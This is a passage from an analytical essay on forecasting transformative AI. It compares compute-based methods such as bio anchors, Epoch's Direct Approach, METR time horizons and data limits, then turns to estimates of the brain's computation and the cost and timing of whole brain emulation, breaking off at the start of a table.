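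Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that none has appeared since 2020, that progress has come largely from more compute, and that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes Cotra's result. It still credits Yudkowsky with predicting an earlier date than hers. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find another method before the 2050s.

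The forum essay *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel, but not when an estimate is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. It gives the worm calculation as an example. The essay also counts reasoning models, which use more compute when they run, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A reader replies in a comment that this boost is limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

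Yudkowsky has the better argument about the anchors. Nothing since 2020 has shown that transformative AI needs as much computation as a brain uses, let alone as much as evolution used. But a forecaster can reject every anchor and still use effective compute to compare models.

Astral Codex Ten goes too far, though, in ruling out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. Cotra's horizon is the time before a model gets useful feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Today's models learned mostly by predicting the next token, so their success on long tasks is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training transfers to longer tasks. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, is also well below the short-horizon median, at about $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, assuming the standard rate of efficiency gains.

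### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, introduced in 2023, uses a scaling law rather than a comparison with the brain to estimate how much compute a model would need to write a scientific paper that an expert couldn't tell from a human one.

The link between loss and this test is statistical. Write $L$ for the model's loss and $E$ for the loss of a perfect predictor. Each token that the model writes gives an ideal judge, on average, about $L - E$ units of evidence that a machine wrote it. To be 90 per cent sure, starting from even odds, the judge needs about

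$$n \approx \frac{\ln 9}{L - E}$$

tokens. Human judges are slower, and Epoch's median guess is that they need 53 times as many. Its 80 per cent range for the length of text that has to pass is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

For a text of 21,000 tokens, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, a human would just fail to identify the machine if an ideal judge needed 400 tokens to do so. This corresponds to a gap $L - E$ of about 0.0055, which under Chinchilla's scaling law takes roughly $10^{34}$ FLOP to reach with 2023 methods. Epoch treats such results as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human writing this closely. It therefore moves each estimate two-sevenths of the way towards $10^{25}$ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which lowers this one to about $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

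With Epoch AI's projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050, with a median of 2029. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, an earlier set of default inputs gave a median of 2036 and a 70 per cent chance by 2050. Revising the inputs moved the median by seven years, so neither date should be taken too literally. Epoch AI also says that the output isn't its staff's overall view.

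One clear advantage of the method over the anchors is that researchers can measure loss. But the slowdown factor of 53 came from an internal poll, and the calculation extends Chinchilla's law about ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's own training run. The calculation also describes a model that only imitates human text. Training a model to solve problems may make it more useful while making its text easier to recognise as a machine's.

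### Ten conditions and a 0.4 per cent chance

Enough compute to train a model doesn't guarantee that companies can afford to use it widely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

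| Condition by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than \$25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
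| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying that many probabilities almost always produces a low number, but reply that their steps don't assume any particular route to AGI and that they adjusted each probability for the success of the earlier steps. For instance, they expect that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today.

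Even if the five conditions covering wars, regulation and other disruptions are all set to 100 per cent, the product is only about 1 per cent. The condition with the lowest probability concerns running cost, and it depends on an estimate that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's estimate. At the hardware prices of late 2025, \$25 buys an hour of computing at about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, which is enough for Cotra's transformative model but thousands of times too little to match the higher brain estimate.

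Judging by existing language models, cognitive work appears to need far less than $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. A model that used ten times as much compute per token as Chinchilla and generated 100 tokens a second would run at about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Raising the probability of the running-cost condition to 90 per cent lifts the combined probability to 2.2 per cent. Raising the chip-production condition to 90 per cent as well, because each system needs fewer chips, lifts it to 4.4 per cent. Progress to 2026 therefore makes "under 1 per cent" hard to defend, although the argument for a low number still holds if one accepts the other conditions. The robot condition, for example, applies only to forecasts that include physical work.

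### Measuring what models can do

Researchers can measure trends in capability without settling what transformative AI requires. Like the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, at 167. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

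Training compute alone does not explain scores on the index well. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5's training used less than about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. The points also have no obvious practical meaning. If the index kept rising at its present rate, it would pass 300 in the mid-2030s, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

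METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a more natural unit, the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

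In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautions that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's true horizon could be much longer, and the same limit applies to any more capable model.

### If compute slows down

Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially, which raises the question of what happens to time horizons if compute slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer it with a small economic model. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ the compute used for experiments, and $A$ algorithmic efficiency. They assume that

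$$Y = F(AC) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

In words, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Suppose also that training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute. The growth rates are then related by

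$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1 per cent rise in training compute. Since compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ is constant as well. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizons.

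They tested the inference on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If $\gamma$ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred others from benchmark scores.

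Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 per cent of the variation left after allowing for each model family and benchmark. This rose to 95 per cent when they corrected for large models having too little training data for their size. The slope was about 0.45 on logarithmic scales, so ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard evidence from two model families as decisive.

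They then applied the relationship to OpenAI's own forecast of its computing costs to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. The forecast implies that compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate and that hardware would keep getting cheaper as before. On this path, a model reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

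The delays are longer if the flattening is real. When $\gamma$ falls as compute rises, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The weakest step is the claim that slower growth in experimental compute would slow algorithmic progress. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have proportional growth rates, so the historical data alone can't show that slowing one would slow the other. The claim depends on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research speed up progress without more compute.

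More recent data also fit the model badly. The paper used a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, but estimates from 2026 are about four months. In the model, this would require compute to grow about 75 per cent faster on a logarithmic scale, and Epoch's measurements show no such acceleration. Training by trial and error and longer reasoning are likely reasons for the shorter doubling time, and the paper's compute series excludes the compute used to run models. If time horizons doubled every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, they would reach one month (167 working hours) by mid-2027, two years before the paper's no-slowdown date and well before the slowdown it assumes.

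From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. In the slower case, compute grows 287-fold between 2030 and 2056. If time horizons kept pace, they would also grow about 287-fold, so a one-month horizon would become 24 years. At today's pace, the same increase would take less than three years. Even after a severe slowdown, AI systems could be very capable by the 2050s, provided that the relationship holds that far beyond anything METR can test.

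### Training data

All these conversions assume that developers have enough data to make good use of their compute. With a fixed amount of text, extra parameters help less and less. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would have used all of it between 2026 and 2032.

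Chinchilla's proportions, about 20 tokens per parameter, show what that stock can support. Since $C \approx 6ND$ and $N = D/20$,

$$C \approx 0.3\,D^2,$$

and 300 trillion tokens are enough for about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. If the largest run grew 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach this around the start of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra text would exhaust the stock sooner. The $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run that might be feasible in 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens, and the slower case's run in 2056 would need 14 quadrillion, nearly 50 times the estimated stock.

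The Direct Approach has the same problem. Its formula for loss includes a term for limited data, $411 \times D^{-0.28}$, which more parameters cannot reduce. With 300 trillion tokens of training data, the gap $L - E$ can't fall below about 0.036, and a human judge could then identify the model after roughly 3,000 tokens. Raising this to 21,000, as in the example above, would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ tokens of training data. Under this scaling law, which was fitted to human text, a model trained only on human text therefore can't reach the threshold.

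Models can extend the supply of training data by rewriting existing text, producing worked solutions and creating examples of tasks that rarely appear online. But a model trained on its own unfiltered output learns little new, so the gain from synthetic data depends on selecting good examples. Forecasters also can't assume that a synthetic token reduces loss as much as a human-written one did in the Chinchilla experiments.

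In reinforcement learning, a model learns from outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical proof is valid. It can therefore learn from problems that nobody has written solutions for, which requires no new human text but takes a lot of compute. A model that learns by predicting 100,000 tokens of text gets feedback on every token, while one that writes 100,000 tokens to solve a problem may get feedback only on whether the answer was right. According to a comment on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, current reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary training on text, although the comment gives no calculation.

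Cotra's $H$ was meant to capture this problem. Longer tasks require more compute for each piece of feedback, so developers who run short of text may exchange a limit on data for a higher compute requirement. Cotra suggests that this requirement could be reduced if people rate intermediate steps, developers break long tasks into shorter ones, or skills learned over minutes carry over to work that lasts days.

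Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in software, which supplies most of METR's tasks. Time horizons may therefore grow faster than a model's ability to manage a company or run a long scientific project, where success is harder to judge and feedback can take years.

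## How much computation a human brain represents

Cotra's forecast puts the human brain at about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$. Other published figures are as high as $10^{43}$. The figures differ so much partly because they are estimates of two different quantities.

An estimate of the brain's computation can mean either the computing power needed to match the brain's performance by any method (a functional match) or the computing power needed to emulate a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would contain the memory itself, or report that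 there was none.

Carlsmith tried four methods in his study of functional match. He compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at an existing one. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a branching fibre to synapses, the junctions where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main method, which he calls mechanistic, assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's biology.

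The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. In a simple model, a spike arriving at a synapse costs about one FLOP. He allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated. The low and high estimates are then

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \quad\text{and}\quad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

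The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for $10^{11}$ neurons gives the same range, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. The upper figure would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 1952 description of how electrical channels in a neuron's membrane open and close. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

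The firing rate greatly affects the result. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s assumed only 1,000 connections per neuron, at the low end of Carlsmith's range, but 200 calculations per second for each connection.

Carlsmith assumes that the same estimate covers learning and other kinds of signalling, such as slower chemical signals. Most of these signals are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, but he is less sure about learning. Some evidence points to much higher totals. One research group needed such a large artificial network to predict the behaviour of a single neuron that doing the same for the whole brain could take $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Other arguments favour a lower figure, since neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds these arguments more convincing.

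### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, and scale up. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take

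$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{9}$$

instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole, ten times his estimate of 1988. This is only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec acknowledged was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that would do the work of whole groups of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison only weakly supports his estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth or a third would have sounded just as plausible.

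The choice of scaling factor is a more serious problem. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of size would give only $10^{12}$. Carlsmith considers factors from $10^3$ to $10^6$, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it adapts to changes in light and can anticipate movement. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output seem to need $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, although Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures. Multiplying them by his scaling factors gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the brain.

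Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 takes about $10^9$ FLOP per image. People can recognise ten images a second, so matching that rate takes $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that human-level recognition would need 100 times more and that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. That gives $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions widen the range to between $10^{13}$ and $3 \times 10^{17}$. He calls his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence that either estimate is right.

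### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information at a given temperature, is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. With the brain's power supply, an ideal computer could therefore erase

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits a second. If each FLOP erased one bit, that would also be the maximum in FLOP/s. At eight bits per FLOP it falls to about $10^{21}$, and with the multiplier circuits in present-day chips to about $10^{19}$.

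This isn't a strict upper bound on what a computer would need, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP. In theory, a machine can perform very complicated computations while erasing few bits. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the true requirement is far below the limit. He agrees that it is unlikely to be higher, but he relies more on general arguments about how much energy the brain's hardware uses than on the Landauer limit.

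Carlsmith covers communication capacity only briefly. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, roughly estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip, which suggests $10^{14}$ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of how fast supercomputers search a network. By that measure, the brain would manage $2 \times 10^{13}$ to $6 \times 10^{14}$ steps a second. Supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which gives $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the brain. This assumes that the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

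| Method | FLOP/s for a functional match |
|---|---|
| Modelling the mechanisms | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Retina, from artificial networks | $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Visual cortex | $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Energy limit | at most $10^{19}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Communication | below $10^{14}$, or $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ |

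Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain. He puts the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s at below 10 per cent. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he cautions that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. He is a philosopher by training. Neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

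A single H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so if Carlsmith is right, hardware fast enough to run such a system has existed for years. Creating the system could take far more computation than running it. For example, the image classifier ResNet-152 takes about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one image, but training it took a billion times as much.

### Levels of detail in an emulation

How much computation a brain emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to include. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail and estimates the computation required to emulate a human brain in real time at every level except the coarsest and the quantum level.

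| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | not estimated | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | $10^{18}$ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in parts of each neuron | $10^{22}$ | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^{6}$ |
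| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ | $10^{8}$ |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | $10^{30}$ | $10^{9}$ |
| 10 | Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{14}$ |

These are rough estimates, and two of the roadmap's figures appear to be mistakes. The roadmap gives $10^{18}$ FLOP per second for level 4, but its inputs of $10^{15}$ connections, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 updates a second multiply to $10^{19}$. An appendix lists a memory requirement of $1.12 \times 10^{28}$ bits for a detailed model, but the inputs multiply to $1.12 \times 10^{17}$. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for memory.

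An emulation can leave out detail below a given level only if that detail doesn't affect larger-scale behaviour, or if a simple rule can summarise its effect. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, because one can predict what a program will do without tracking the currents in each transistor. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain lacks scale separation, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

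At a 2007 workshop, most participants in an informal poll thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two favoured coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even levels 4 to 6 span $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range.

### The 2025 estimate

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a brain at human scale would take about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) of memory. The full report considers two simplified models. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five connected parts with their own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

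*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo whose author used an AI model for many of the calculations, gives $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s for the five-part model, 98 per cent of it for synapses. It counts 170 trillion synapses. Simulators typically update every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, so about eight operations per update would account for the total:

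$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19}.$$

Most of these updates do very little, because a typical synapse receives a spike only about once a second or less. If the simulator did the same eight operations for each synapse only once a second, it would need about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the synapses, close to Carlsmith's central estimate. So most of the gap between $10^{15}$ and $10^{19}$ comes from recalculating idle synapses, and little of it comes from extra biological detail.

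Event-driven simulation avoids this waste by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, even for the five-part model. That seems too high if Hodgkin–Huxley neurons account for 2 per cent of the computation, as in the memo's breakdown. These neurons change continuously and still need regular updates, so the saving could then be at most a factor of 50. The memo's estimate is $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, after allowing for some learning and other overheads.

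Intel's Hala Point, a research system built for event-driven simulation, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth of the synapses in a human brain. Event-driven simulation also saves less computation in dense networks that fire often, because tracking so many events takes computation too.

### Why memory and data movement run out first

Most of an emulation's memory stores the wiring. The memo estimates about 100 bits per synapse to record what it connects to, its strength, its type and its position, or about 2 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the 1 to 3 petabytes in the 2025 estimate takes 12,500 to 37,500 of them.

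Event-driven arithmetic would need fewer chips than that. The H100's matrix circuits don't help simulate neurons, and without them its peak speed is $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. At that speed, the memo's $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s would take about 4,500 to 15,000 chips. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 200,000 chips, but they would spend most of their time waiting for data. Reading 1 to 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second means moving one to three bytes for every operation, and an H100 can do about 20 such operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

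Reading data from memory slows language models much less than it slows brain simulations, because a chip can read a model's parameter once and use it for many tokens. A simulated synapse's state is useful only for that synapse, and the chip does a handful of operations on it before it has to fetch the next. Spikes also have to reach neurons stored on other chips, and the links between chips are slower than memory. A 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and communication delays were important bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it tested.

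The links between chips, like the slow memory discussed in the Asterisk essay, have fallen further behind arithmetic speed. They have improved only about 1.4× every two years, compared with 3× for peak arithmetic speed. Memory capacity has also lagged. The El Capitan supercomputer is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. A projection based on FLOP alone therefore exaggerates how quickly computers are approaching what an emulation needs.

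Sandberg and Bostrom instead expected processing speed to be harder to achieve than storage, though they warned that access to memory was improving slowly. Storage had already been a problem for Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths that his brain simulation needed, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

Memory could also limit a functional match. Moravec allowed one byte for each of $10^{14}$ synapses, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, although one H100 can do enough arithmetic to meet Carlsmith's central estimate. This memory requirement is much less certain for a functional match than for an emulation, because a functional match need not store anything for each synapse.

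### What the estimates leave out

Neither model in the 2025 report includes glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Five parts per neuron may also be too few. If each neuron needed 500 parts, the computation for neurons would rise from about $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, twice the original total. With event-driven synapses, neurons would then account for almost all of the computation.

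The models also lack long-term changes in synapses, so they could not form new memories. According to the memo, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but probably not longer. Learning over hours and days depends on gene activity and protein production. Drugs, stress and lack of sleep also affect this learning. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might be recognisably similar to the original person at first, then become less like them over time.

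Researchers cannot easily measure these rules because they would need to follow individual synapses in a working brain for days, and the imaging methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue. Rules that fit laboratory experiments may not hold for natural brain activity.

Simulating slow chemistry might not add much arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of $10^{25}$ FLOP/s for level 6 assumes that the computer updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. If once a second were enough for most of them, the total would fall to about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. The computer would still need as much memory, because it has to store every concentration. At one byte each, the $10^{18}$ values would fill the memory of 12.5 million H100s.

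All these figures are for running an emulation whose parameters are already known. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate the computation needed to fit the parameters to measurements of a real brain, because it varies too much with the model and the data. Computing power is also not the only obstacle. Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, even though one modern chip could easily simulate its roughly 300 neurons and scientists have known its wiring for nearly forty years.

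## When simulating a human brain becomes feasible

Forecasters have usually predicted when brain simulation will become feasible by estimating how fast the brain computes, then extending the price trend of computers until a machine that fast becomes affordable. These hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate, but nobody has emulated a human brain, mainly because nobody has measured one in close to enough detail.

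### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1998, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take $10^{14}$ instructions a second and 100 terabytes of memory, and he predicted that cheap machines would do so in the 2020s. At late-2025 prices, AI chips that perform $10^{14}$ operations a second cost about \$1,100, so he was right about speed. He was less accurate about memory, since \$1,100 worth of chips has roughly a ten-thousandth of his estimate in fast memory.

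Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation the same year in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He thought human-level intelligence would need $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, and he expected the largest computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Frontier, a supercomputer that opened in 2022, performs about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, so the largest computers also reached the upper figure on time. Both forecasts were about matching the brain's function, which probably takes much less computing power than emulating it.

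Forecasts for simulations of individual neurons have also done well. In 2019, *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* described simulating 6 billion neurons, over a third of the number in the human cortex, and predicted that the supercomputers of the 2020s could simulate the whole brain. Two groups have since run models with 86 billion neurons.

The most careful early attempt to date emulation itself came from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. His model requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a working scanner and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a program. If $M(t)$ is the computing speed that a dollar buys in year $t$, $B$ the budget and $C$ the speed an emulation needs, then

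$$M(T_{\text{hardware}}) \times B = C$$

gives the year in which the hardware becomes affordable. Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing the inputs at random:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | around detailed electrical models of neurons, give or take a level |
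| Hardware budget | \$1 million to \$1 billion, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale |
| Speed per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of historical data |
| Start of large-scale research | any time in the following 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn to interpret scans | a wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

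The median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

These dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20 per cent of all scenarios, computing power levels off too early for emulation. If those count as failures, half of all scenarios succeed by about 2072. With a different set of historical prices, the median date among successful scenarios is earlier, 2059, because slow hardware turns many late successes into failures. In that case 51 per cent of scenarios fail, so there is no year by which half succeed.

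Sandberg's budget limit now looks low, since a single AI site can cost more than \$20 billion. A budget 25 times larger would bring the hardware date forward by about eight years if price-performance improves 1.49× a year. His other inputs are harder to check. He describes them as largely his own guesses, and he gives neuroscience a 30-year spread because nobody knows how long it will take.

### What one emulation would cost now

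Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs. This fits the 2025 report's memory requirement, which works out to 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. Storing extra information for learning would increase the number somewhat, and leaving out the weakest synapses would reduce it somewhat, so 10,000 to 40,000 is a reasonable range.

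The largest data centre has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run roughly 40 to 150 such emulations if somebody had the data to build them and the network could carry their signals. At a rental price of \$2 per chip-hour, running one at the speed of a real brain would cost \$20,000 to \$80,000 an hour. A year of continuous running would cost \$175 million to \$700 million, which a large company could afford today.

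To compete with human workers, emulations would have to become about a thousand times cheaper. Starting from 2026, that takes 17 years (until 2043) if price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year, 38 years (2064) at 1.2×, and 72 years (2098) at 1.1×.

Even the first of these dates may be too early, because price-performance measures arithmetic, while memory limits this emulation. Over the twenty years between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, the memory of top supercomputers grew about 0.6 times as fast as their speed on a logarithmic scale. If the price of memory lags to the same extent, a thousandfold fall in that price would take 29 years instead of 17, until about 2055.

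### More detailed emulations

At finer levels of detail, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, so the number of chips is the required FLOP/s divided by an H100's speed without its matrix circuits, $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. The last three columns show how many years it would take for an hour of emulation to cost \$40 at different rates of improvement.

| Model | H100s | Cost per hour now | 1.49× a year | 1.2× | 1.1× |
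|---|---|---|---|---|---|
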